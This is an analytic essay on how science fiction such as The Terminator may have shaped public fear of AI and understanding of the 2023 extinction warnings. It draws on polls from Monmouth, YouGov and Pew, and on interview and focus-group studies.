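All these studies compare people who have seen more science fiction with people who have seen less. To find out what science fiction has done to beliefs about AI, researchers would want to compare people who have seen or heard of it with people who have not, but almost nobody in the United States or Britain is in the second group. In *Envisioning AI futures*, an interview study of students in Budapest, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) note that the familiar plots reach even people who have never seen the films, through stock photographs, memes and everyday conversation.

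In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained the difficulty by imagining that everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Studies comparing people with and without lung cancer, he wrote, would then lead researchers to conclude that the disease was genetic. Smoking would still cause most cases, but it could not explain why one person fell ill and another did not, because everybody smoked.

Studies that find almost no effect of watching science fiction on fear of AI can be correct about extra viewing and still miss a large effect on everyone. As an invented example, suppose that knowing the plot of The Terminator raises the share of people who worry about AI from 25% to 45%, and that seeing the film again, or seeing others like it, adds nothing. If everyone knows the plot, about 45% of fans and non-fans alike would be worried. A survey would find no relationship between viewing and worry,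 although the film had caused almost half of the worry.

Gerbner's followers have long defended their small correlations by arguing that light viewers of television live among heavy viewers, so comparing the two groups understates television's effect. The argument is sound, but the lack of an unexposed control group only makes a large effect possible and is not evidence for one. The theory is also very hard to disprove, because it predicts a small difference between viewers and non-viewers, and its supporters can explain the absence of any difference by saying that everyone has absorbed the message.

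The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes a book on autonomous weapons in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre wonders how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Scharre asks whether people would fear lethal machines at all without visions of killer robots. Nobody can run that experiment, which would also require removing older works such as R.U.R. and Colossus.

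Asking people whether science fiction changed their views of AI can't settle the question, because someone who grew up with these films can't know what they would think without them. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI, and 113 said it had, at least a little. The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online forums, some of them about science fiction, and about a third of the respondents had doctorates. Only 16 of the 121 called the influence extreme, and 71 expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, so science fiction had evidently not taught them only to fear AI.

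Comparing polls from different years is a weak substitute for a control group. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed between the polls of 1987 and 2015, although Terminator 2, The Matrix and Ex Machina all came out in between. That counts against the idea that each new wave of frightening films made people noticeably more afraid. Fewer people expected more good than harm by 2015, which the films might help explain, but so might many other developments in computing over those 28 years. The first Terminator film came out three years before the 1987 poll, so neither poll shows what Americans thought before it.

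Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of science fiction, because countries differ in more than their stories. Japan has friendlier fictional robots than the United States, but it also has a different economy, an older population, and a different history of using real robots. Any of these could explain a gap between Japanese and American survey answers.

### What two disaster films did to their audiences

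Films about nuclear war and climate change allow a better test because researchers knew the release dates in advance and could question people before and after. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched The Day After on the American network ABC. The film, in which Soviet missiles strike Kansas and Missouri, was bleak, realistic for television, and about a danger that existed.

William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast, and published the results in 1986 as *Before and After The Day After*. Opinions had hardly changed, which they called "unexpected". Weeks of publicity and argument had preceded the broadcast, so some people may have changed their minds before the first interviews. Americans had also lived with nuclear weapons for nearly forty years, so a film could not tell them much they didn't know. AI was far less familiar when *The Terminator*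 came out in 1984, so that film may have influenced people more, though no pollster seems to have checked.

The Day After Tomorrow (2004), in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days, had clearer effects on the people who saw it. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before its release and again some weeks after. Of those who had seen it, 83% were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. The difference remained after he controlled for politics and other characteristics. But only about one in ten American adults had seen the film, and he found no change in worry among the public as a whole.

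People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. A 2006 British study by Thomas Lowe and colleagues reduces that problem because it questioned cinema-goers before and after they watched it. Afterwards, they were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events, apparently because they had trouble telling the film's science from its spectacle.

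That combination fits Bader's remark about fear. A film about killer robots could make an AI catastrophe seem more horrible but less likely, and a question about how afraid people are would measure only the combined effect. This may be one reason the relationship between viewing and fear of AI is so small. It is a guess, because none of the AI studies measured the two judgments separately in the same people before and after a film.

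It is also uncertain how long such effects last, as pollsters rarely question the same people again a few weeks later. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that false claims in a story persuaded readers more after two weeks than immediately afterwards, possibly because readers remembered the claim but forgot its source. If films work the same way, an experiment that measures opinions ten minutes after a clip could miss much of the effect.

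### How large the effect could be

In the one large survey that asked about fear, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. Devoted fans were also more opposed to autonomous weapons, but watching more science fiction was not associated with less support for AI in general. The best estimate is therefore that watching more science fiction increases fear slightly or not at all. The Chapman correlation implies a difference of about four points between heavier and lighter viewers, which is too small to account for the 44% of Americans who told Monmouth in 2015 that they were worried about human survival.

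Growing up in a culture full of such stories could have a larger effect, and the disaster films give some reason to expect that it raises concern. It probably doesn't explain all of that concern, since some of the Britons whom Cave and colleagues surveyed were worried by an idea they said they had never heard before.

The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger uses the term "sci-fi alibi" for researchers' habit of saying that people who worry about a new technology have watched too many films, which lets the researchers avoid answering the worry. Pintér (2026) discusses the idea in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on AI and robots in science fiction. Pintér concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on their opinions is complex and depends heavily on context.

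Answers to an open-ended question that Brewer and colleagues asked in 2020 support the first part of that conclusion. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than other people to think of a fictional machine when they heard "artificial intelligence", but they were no more likely to think of a danger.

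## Did familiar stories make expert warnings easier to grasp?

Science fiction could have made the expert warnings of 2023 quicker to grasp without frightening anyone. A person who thinks of Skynet on hearing "artificial intelligence" may not be afraid of AI, but they already have a rough idea of what an expert means by warning that AI could wipe out humanity, whether or not they believe the warning.

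Mirror bacteria are a useful contrast because no famous film is about them. They are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Ruth would need several minutes of explanation before she could decide whether to worry about them, but almost none to understand that a machine might turn on the people who built it.

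The claim that familiar stories made expert warnings easier to grasp needs different evidence from the claim that films made people afraid. If watching films creates fear, people who watch more of them should be more afraid, though surveys find at most a slight difference. But knowing one plot, even second-hand, is enough to follow a one-sentence warning, so lifelong fans and people who avoid the genre should understand it about equally fast. People can also understand a warning instantly and still think it ridiculous.

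### What students in Budapest imagined

The best direct evidence that people already have such a plot in mind comes from Vicsek and Pinter, who interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest about the long-term future of AI and robots. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

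The interviewers began by asking what the students associated with AI. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected. This matters because a person can picture a disaster clearly without expecting it.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted. When they tried to imagine a bad future, many thought first of The Terminator, while others named The Matrix or the television series Black Mirror. One described people running from flames and fighting robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

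About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand for what they meant. When the interviewer asked one woman about a bad distant future, she just said, "Like the Matrix!" An expert who wants to talk about losing control of AI can rely on the same shared knowledge. But The Matrix contains a war, a world ruled by machines and a population that can't tell what is real, so the woman and the interviewer could have had different disasters in mind without noticing.

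Some students had never seen the films they cited. One man said The Terminator had influenced him even though he hadn't seen it. A woman who didn't watch science fiction had picked up stories of machine takeovers from other people and from jokes online. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted.

The students had more trouble describing good futures. Most of their descriptions were short and general, such as better healthcare and education, or close to what already existed, such as robots that wash the dishes. Hardly anyone named a film. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people find it easier to imagine what popular stories have already described for them. They may be right, but disasters may be easier to imagine than happy societies even without films, and the study included no students who had grown up without these stories.

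Most students understood the disasters but did not expect them to happen. They generally thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they placed such events 100 to 200 years in the future. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The woman who said "Like the Matrix!" also said that she had first thought of The Matrix and Blade Runner, but on reflection didn't think things would turn out that way. A few students had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

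By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied more on that experience and less on films than students in the first round had, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that fluent chatbots made the old plots more plausible, while others felt that using a chatbot had shown them how exaggerated the plots were. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed a different group of 30 students in each round, so some of the difference between rounds could be chance.

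Sixty students in one city can't represent Hungarians in general, let alone Americans of Ruth's age. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and they have probably seen more bleak films. Their nationality may matter less than it seems, since the films they named were Western and none of them mentioned a Hungarian story.

The interview questions are a bigger problem, because people asked to invent a terrible future with robots will naturally think of futures they have seen on screen. The interviewers also did not test how well the students understood an expert's warning. The study shows that nearly all of the students had a ready-made disaster in mind, but not that this would help them understand Hinton's warnings. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by giving some people a short warning about AI and others an equally short one about mirror bacteria, then asking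 both groups to explain what might go wrong.

### A technology people knew from Star Trek

The idea of films as shorthand comes from *Science fiction fears* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), a study of 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Participants named more than 40 books and films in total.

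Nanotechnology was the subject participants knew mainly from fiction. Asked whether they had heard of it, one participant replied that nanobots had rebuilt Red Dwarf, the spaceship in a British television comedy. Others had seen tiny robots heal an android on Star Trek. Nanotechnology also worried participants least of the three technologies. GM crops worried them most, although they could hardly think of a story about such crops, and some ended up suggesting Jack and the Beanstalk.

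In this case fiction gave people a way to talk about an unfamiliar technology without making them afraid of it, as the legibility argument requires. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that many of the nanotechnology stories people remembered were about medicine. But people also knew the frightening ones, in which swarms of nanobots take over the world, and mostly laughed at them.

Hughes and Kitzinger think news coverage affected people's attitudes more than fiction did, particularly coverage of who was developing a technology and why. One participant thought of killer plants when asked about GM crops, but another in the group found the comparison irrelevant and worried about multinational companies selling farmers both the seeds and the chemicals.

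### Films in the warnings of 2023

According to the BBC, the British television presenter who thought of Skynet when the extinction statement came out prefaced the remark with "as somebody who has no experience of this". The presenter did not know the technical argument but could still ask the researcher a sensible question. It is impossible to say how much the films helped, because people can understand the word "extinction" without them.

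The Center for AI Safety's use of WALL-E is a clearer example. Dependence on machines, which the Center called enfeeblement, is harder to picture than an attack. The film shows it in a few minutes, with contented people who can barely stand up. Hardly anyone leaves WALL-E frightened of robots, so if the film helped people understand the warning, it did so without priming them to be afraid.

Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher whom the BBC also interviewed, uses The Matrix to start conversations with her clients about deepfakes and misinformation. She rejected the warning about extinction, calling it "really irresponsible". She evidently finds films useful for explaining dangers, even those the films are not about.

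Before the extinction statement, some writers used films to explain the warnings. In *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, an April 2023 column in BusinessWorld, the writer asked whether AI was comparable to the atomic bomb and answered that it depended on one's taste in science fiction. The columnist wrote that "just about everyone" had heard of Skynet but still explained it for younger readers, apparently suspecting that fewer people knew the plot than the name.

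The political scientist Drezner suggests in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people reached for films because they make sense of a new problem by using whatever example comes to mind, and human history contains very few examples of a technology threatening to end the world. He quotes the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had heard that the old man who created AI thought it unsafe because AIs had minds of their own, and who wondered if he was in a movie. Snoop Dogg had grasped who was worried and roughly why, but he made the danger sound more like Skynet waking up than like the researchers' argument about badly chosen goals.

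A film supposedly influenced policy too. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" the order.

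Reed's remark does not support so strong a claim. In the months before the order, Biden had discussed AI with his cabinet, his science advisers and technology executives. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien attribute Biden's interest in labelling AI-generated content to such fakes. He was already holding long meetings on AI in June, before the film reached cinemas in July. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but after months of briefings he was less likely than almost anyone to need a film to understand it.

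All these people used films to talk about AI, and some of them would probably have understood the warnings just as well without them.

### Terminators in the newspapers

Many people who warn about AI wish journalists would leave The Terminator out of their coverage. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. She said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's warnings included a Terminator. The institute has since sponsored competitions for stories and television scripts in which AI turns out well.

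Yudkowsky complained about the same pictures in a 2018 interview. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that films had damaged work on AI risk. She said people picture robots that hate humanity and come after it with guns, and naturally conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous.

The campaign against autonomous weapons shows that this fear is reasonable. Charli Carpenter interviewed campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she explains that journalists were already comparing such weapons to the Terminator in 2007. When worried scientists asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they thought people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. They did not launch a campaign until 2013, six years after scientists began to raise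 the alarm.

The organisations had judged their opponents correctly. At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned The Terminator or RoboCop. Carpenter noticed that supporters of the weapons were the ones who brought up science fiction, to make the campaigners' arguments look like hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from Terminator 2 and promised to be "objective".

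Politicians have used the resemblance in the same way. Butterick quotes an American congressman who argued for light regulation on the grounds that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". He dismissed the film's scenario without addressing the researchers' argument, since few of them expect an army of robots.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like a film. Most of their own students instead accepted that there was something in the films but placed it a century or two away. For an advocate who expects the danger within decades, that is not much better than dismissal. Hinton's warning was partly about timing, since he had come to expect machines smarter than people much sooner than he once had.

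Other advocates think it is a mistake to disown The Terminator. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called skluug argued that the film and the serious warnings both rest on the ideas that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. skluug wrote that if someone says AI risk is nothing like The Terminator and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood, and will feel stupid for having had a fairly good idea of the problem.

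The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, published that April. He wished the issue "were legible to more people" and wrote that far more of them would watch a good film than read Bostrom's book on it. He admitted that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun. He therefore suggested that an AI safety researcher asked "Like the Terminator?" at a party should say "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is about Skynet, not androids.

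Yglesias also thought that worried researchers should embrace the films because unworried ones find them so annoying. He cited a BBC article that compared the Terminator films to Jaws, which gave people a distorted idea of sharks. But the annoyance shows only that some researchers believe the films affect public opinion, and they could be wrong. Their complaint is also about fear, so it is little evidence of whether the films help people understand anything.

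Others in the effective altruism movement replied that the audience matters. A government official or an engineer may decide within seconds whether to listen to a stranger, and might conclude that the stranger got the idea from a film. Someone who had experience explaining AI risk answered that the comparison had made the danger feel more real to listeners, who easily set aside the time travel.

The people in this dispute had little evidence beyond personal experience. The 2021 experiment with pictures of AI suggests that, at least in the short term, menacing images such as Skynet don't make people laugh off a warning. But its participants were judging AI in general, and an official deciding whether to risk a career on the subject may react differently.

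The weapons campaign tried something close to what Yglesias recommended. It called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because ordinary people would understand the name. But it said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and it used legal terms with governments. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that it was effective to mention science fiction and then drop it. The phrase did not change public opinion, but Carpenter said it seemed to affect press coverage, so the name may have attracted attention without adding to people's fear.

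### When the film is about the wrong danger

A second group of critics thinks people take the films too seriously. *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi* (2022), a post on the American technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, contrasts most modern science fiction with The Jetsons, a cartoon in which a helpful robot does the housework. The post argues that "relentless dystopianism" strongly shapes what the public and politicians believe about AI, and that society is worse off for it.

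After the warnings of 2023, critics applied this argument to specific proposals. They said that pauses, legal moratoria and licences for advanced AI appeal to people who have spent decades watching computers rebel in fiction. But a moratorium may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements. Licences may hold back innovation and competition. The critics wanted policymakers to allow for fiction's distorting influence before making decisions.

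Most of this is an ordinary argument about regulation, because moratoria and licences would have the same drawbacks if nobody had ever made a film about AI. The part about fiction holds only if films made people favour stricter rules, and there is little sign of that in the surveys of viewers.

Films can also push policy in the opposite direction. Reynolds (2023) collected references to The Terminator by American defence officials. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made decisions faster than people could. The natural response to this fear of falling behind is to build such weapons sooner. In 2016 General Paul Selva used the same film to ask how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind. His concern is much closer to the fear of losing control.

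Reynolds worries that both kinds of talk distract people from less exciting military uses of AI, such as software that analyses intelligence or helps to choose targets. This seems the more convincing version of the objection, because people who have learned to look out for Terminators may overlook such software.

But most people seem to know roughly what is fact and what is fiction. Of Hughes and Kitzinger's 20 groups, only one confused the two in the way that scientists complain about. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and based their idea of human cloning on films. When participants in other groups were wrong about what a technology could already do, they were often too hopeful. Some believed that stem cell research had already made face and limb transplants possible, and news reports had encouraged such beliefs.

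Familiar stories can still lead people to quickly grasp the wrong danger. That can be worse than confusion, because someone who thinks they have understood will not ask for the explanation that a confused listener might request.

### Why 2023 and not 2014?

The Terminator was 30 years old when Hawking warned about AI in December 2014, and almost everyone knew the plot. Yet only 27% of Americans told YouGov that AI would probably end humanity, and the warning did not lead to international summits. That percentage is an imperfect measure of how many people Hawking persuaded, but newspapers and governments clearly paid much more attention to the 2023 warning. The story was just as familiar in 2014, so its familiarity can't by itself explain the difference.

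One new story was M3GAN, a film about a murderous robot doll, which reached American cinemas in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. But such films had been coming out for decades, so one more can't have made the idea much easier to understand.

Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, had raised a similar question about autonomous weapons. American films and television showed many kinds of robot, including armed ones that behaved well, so she asked why stories of robot uprisings had become politically prominent at that time. She suspected that people were worried about the ethics of letting machines kill and had picked out the stories that expressed that worry.

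Fiction can still be part of the explanation if it worked together with something that did change. Dry grass doesn't explain why a fire started on a particular afternoon, but a match dropped on wet grass would have gone out. A simple model makes the argument more exact. Let *R* be how strongly the public responds to a warning, *F* how familiar people are with stories about dangerous AI, and *T* how credible recent events make the warning:

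*R* = *aF* + *bT* + *cFT*

Here *a* is the effect of the stories alone, *b* is the effect of events alone, and *c* is the extra effect of having both. If *F* is the same in both years, the response changes by (*b* + *cF*) × (*T* in 2023 − *T* in 2014). The term *aF* cancels out, so the stories contribute to the change only if *c* is not zero, meaning that they make people respond more or less strongly to the same events.

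The value of *c* should be positive if films helped people understand the warnings, and negative if the resemblance to a film mainly made the warnings look silly. If it is negative, the response in 2023 would have been stronger without *The Terminator*. To measure *c*, researchers would need to compare people who lived through the same events but knew the stories to different degrees. That is very hard in the United States or Britain, where nearly everyone knows them.

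The history of asteroid tracking offers some support for a combined effect of real events and fiction. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who has described how the world watched a comet strike Jupiter, and how the films Deep Impact and Armageddon then drew wide attention. The comet hit in 1994, four years before the films came out. The comet and the films coincided with lasting support from both American parties for tracking dangerous asteroids. Ord was not optimistic that other dangers would follow the same course.

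In the British focus groups, too, a film was rarely enough by itself. Hughes and Kitzinger found that when participants argued that a frightening story might come true, they cited real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease or the invasion of Iraq. Only one group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. They thought of films in which machines recognise people on sight, and connected these with the suspicion they had faced since the 11 September 2001 attacks. Other participants knew similar films but had not had the same experience.

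In 2014 Hawking was talking about a technology that did not exist, and he was a physicist, not an AI researcher. By the spring of 2023 anyone could type a question into ChatGPT and get a fluent answer, and some of the people giving the warning had built the technology. These differences probably explain the change much better than films do. The films may have made it easier to understand what Hinton was afraid of, but they gave no evidence about whether he was right.

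If familiar stories did make expert warnings easier to grasp, they probably helped most in early 2023, when the news was full of AI and many people had never used a chatbot. By Vicsek and Pinter's second round of interviews, students could draw on their own experience. Some took the old stories more seriously because a chatbot could already talk like a person.

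## What rose in 2023, and did it last?

Polls that asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it found that fear of AI had risen. By 2023, more Americans were worried that AI might threaten human survival, more Britons counted it among the likeliest causes of extinction, and the general mood about AI had become gloomier. American concern about extinction then fell by about ten points and regained most of that loss in 2025, while the gloomier mood lasted.

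Few polls can show whether fear of AI catastrophe rose in 2023 or whether it lasted. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-term trends, notes that comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. A poll with no earlier version is little use for measuring change, because comparing it with a differently worded poll can mislead. In April 2023, a pollster could get a result of 9% or 46% depending on how it asked Americans about extinction.

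The few questions that pollsters repeated measure different things. Some ask directly about human survival, so they measure the concern people express when prompted. A British tracker compares AI with other dangers, so it measures how much AI stands out among them. The most common kind asks only how people feel about AI in general, and people can feel worse about AI because of lost jobs or cheating students without thinking about extinction.

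### Monmouth's question, eight years apart

In late January 2023, Monmouth University again asked adults by telephone how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Of the 805 surveyed, 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015.

| How worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
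| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The shares of people choosing the middle two answers hardly changed, while the shares choosing the top and bottom answers nearly swapped. That could mean either that some people went from no worry at all to a great deal of it, or that many people each moved one step up the scale. Monmouth's figures can't distinguish the two because it interviewed different people in each poll.

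To see whether chance could explain the 11-point rise, suppose first that both polls were simple random samples. The margin of error for the difference is then

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,005 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 805) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The rise is more than twice that. But real polls are less precise than simple random samples, because pollsters have to give extra weight to people from groups that are hard to reach. Monmouth puts the margin for its 2023 poll at 5.7 points after allowing for this, compared with about 3.5 for a simple random sample of 805. Widening the margin for the difference in the same proportion gives about 7.6 points. The rise is still too large to be chance, though its true size could be anything from about 3 to 19 points. The nine-point rise in the share who were very worried also passes this test, with a margin of about six.

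Guessing can't easily explain the change either. The 2023 answers are not far from the even split that guessing would produce, but people who guess should split the same way every time. An increase in guessing would be surprising, because the share of Americans who had heard the term "artificial intelligence" had risen from 70% to 91%.

The order of the questions is a more serious worry. In 2023 the interviewers asked several questions that have no counterpart in the 2015 results, including some about ChatGPT, facial recognition and students who cheat. Just before the question about human survival, they asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. People who have just thought about regulating AI like a medicine may be more likely to call it dangerous. The effect was probably small, because YouGov's result stayed the same when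 it moved a more alarming question that April, but nobody tested Monmouth's own question order.

Monmouth's polls found that people had become more worried about human survival, but their views of how AI would affect their daily lives had barely changed. The share expecting thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share expecting them to hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 41%, about the same as in 2015 and 1987.

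The share of respondents who thought it a bad idea to let armed drones decide which buildings to attack rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2023. Opinion of robotic nurses, mining machines and automated safety systems at nuclear plants barely changed, and self-driving delivery trucks became slightly more popular. Perhaps people had grown warier of machines that might kill them, but not of machines in general. But a year of war in Ukraine had also put drones in the news, which could have changed opinion of them for reasons that have little to do with AI.

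### Who had become more worried

Monmouth interviewed people two months after ChatGPT's release, but before the Bing conversation, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation. The three later events can't have caused the rise it found, but ChatGPT could have, since 60% of respondents had heard of products like it.

Monmouth found that people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. The share of adults who had heard a lot had almost tripled since 2015, from 12% to 35%. If the news had caused the rise in worry, one would expect the people who followed it to be the most worried. But people who follow AI news may like technology more than others do, which could hide any effect of the news on them.

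The age pattern points the same way, although Monmouth's press release describes it wrongly. According to the text, concern "decreases with age", but the figures beside those words show that it rises:

| Age | Worried in 2015 | Worried in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 42% | 46% |
| 35–54 | 43% | 55% |
| 55 and over | 49% | 61% |

The figures appear to be right and the wording a mistake. The three age groups made up 28%, 33% and 39% of the weighted sample. Weighting the 2023 figures by those shares gives 55%, which matches the published total, while swapping the figures for the youngest and oldest groups gives 53%.

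The share of the youngest adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 45%, yet their worry rose least. The age groups are too small to establish that their worry rose by different amounts, but there is no sign that young people led the increase.

Three months later YouGov found the opposite pattern, with adults under 30 twice as concerned as those over 65. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race and recruited its respondents from an online panel. Monmouth reached about a third of its respondents on landlines. Older people who join online panels are probably more at ease with computers than older people who answer a landline, which might explain some of the difference between the polls.

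YouGov also found that people who often used AI tools were more likely to be concerned about AI (63%) than people who never used them (37%). Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users were not simply more anxious in general. They may have been younger, or using the tools may have convinced them that AI was powerful.

### Some of the change came before ChatGPT

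Monmouth's two polls were eight years apart, so they don't show when worry rose. It may already have passed the earlier 44% by April 2019, when 57% of voters told Rasmussen that AI was at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. But Rasmussen's figure is only weak evidence of this, because a person can call something "somewhat of a threat" without being worried about it.

The evidence is better in Britain, where YouGov asked in 2016 and again in January 2022 whether the government should develop realistic contingency plans for various threats, including robots and AI. Support for planning against AI rose from 27% to 43% between the two polls, the second of which came ten months before ChatGPT. YouGov described this as the biggest change since 2016 for any threat it asked about. Support for pandemic plans rose by only 11 points over the same period, even though a pandemic had just happened.

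COVID-19 may have made people more eager to prepare for all kinds of disasters. Support for nuclear plans rose by only three points, but it started at 76%, so it had less room to rise. In January 2022, a third of Britons still opposed planning for AI, and almost a quarter didn't know.

Over those same years, the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose only from 5% to 7%. People had come to believe that the government should have a plan, but they didn't think AI was much more likely to kill everyone than before.

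### AI among other dangers in Britain

The tracker asks people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The next table shows how often they picked AI and each of the three leading causes.

| When YouGov asked | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Robots or AI | Want a plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% | 43% |
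| 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 61% | 41% | little changed | 7% | 44% |
| Mid-2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% | 64% |

YouGov (2023) compares its latest figures with 2022 figures from before ChatGPT, but it is unclear which poll those came from. It dates the 7% for AI to February 2022, while the results file from YouGov (2022) gives the same 7% for interviews held from 21 to 23 January. YouGov polled again that year after Russia invaded Ukraine and reported that every cause except nuclear war was effectively unchanged. The 2023 article probably used this second poll for comparison. That would also explain why it describes support for AI plans as 20 points higher than the year before, which implies an earlier figure of 44% rather than January's 43%.

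The rise from 7% to 17% is probably too large to be sampling error, which would be two or three points if the 2023 sample was about as large as the 1,747 people polled in January 2022. AI was also the only danger on the list whose percentage rose over those 15 months. YouGov published the result within days of the extinction statement, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was promising that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

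The nuclear war column shows how strongly these answers follow the news. The figure rose 18 points in the weeks after the invasion, but by mid-2023 it had fallen by six, although the war was still going on. AI's ten-point gain might have been a similar jump, caused by headlines and likely to shrink as coverage declined.

In 2023, YouGov found no increase in the share of Britons who thought human extinction likely in their lifetime, which had been 9% in January 2022. AI had, however, become more prominent among the possible causes people imagined. In a separate YouGov survey, 17% of Britons thought first of apocalypse when they thought about AI, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as its effects on jobs and society.

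People are also more likely to pick AI from a list than to name it themselves. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons without a list, only about 9% named AI. Nobody had asked the British public that open question before ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether people had begun to think of AI unprompted.

The British series is hard to follow much further. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) lists another YouGov poll of 2,225 Britons from January 2025, but the entry doesn't include the answers. YouGov later put the pick-three question to Americans. In August 2025, 16% chose AI, ranking it fifth. Six weeks later, 12% chose it and it ranked seventh, just behind a religious apocalypse.

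The lower figure comes from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a survey about a prophecy that the world would end on 23 September. Respondents had just answered questions about the Book of Revelation, which may have made them less likely to think of AI. The four-point drop is also close to what chance could produce. Americans in 2025 were apparently about as likely to pick AI as Britons had been in 2023, but there is no earlier American figure for comparison.

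### The general mood

Pew's question about mood has the best timing, because Pew asked it every year around ChatGPT's release. It asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In AI Impacts' list, the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 15%, then to 10%.

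Concern rose 14 points in one year after barely changing the year before, which is hard to explain as a slow trend. Much of the rise evidently came from people who previously had mixed feelings, since the excited group shrank by only five points. But Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, so much of this concern may have been about other things.

A second question on the list comes from the Center for the Governance of AI, where Zhang and Dafoe ran their 2018 survey. In 2018, 83% agreed that AI requires careful management, compared with 91% in results released in February 2023. AI Impacts warns that the 2023 figures were partial results from an American and European survey and may not be representative. The question is also a poor test of fear, because people can think something needs careful management, as hospitals do, without fearing it. And with 83% already agreeing in 2018, the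 share had little room to rise.

Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, commissioned several surveys asking Americans which of two statements about AI they agreed with. In 2020, about 52% chose the one about AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life, and 33% chose the one about significant risks, whose examples were job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse. By 2026, the risk statement led 49% to 43%.

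It is less clear whether the spring warnings caused the gloomier mood of 2023. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April, and again within days of the extinction statement, how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least a fair amount went from 29% to 32%, and the share who worried a lot or nearly all the time stayed at 8%. Between YouGov's second April poll and its June poll, Hinton resigned and the extinction statement appeared, but support for a six-month pause in some AI development went from 58% to 56%.

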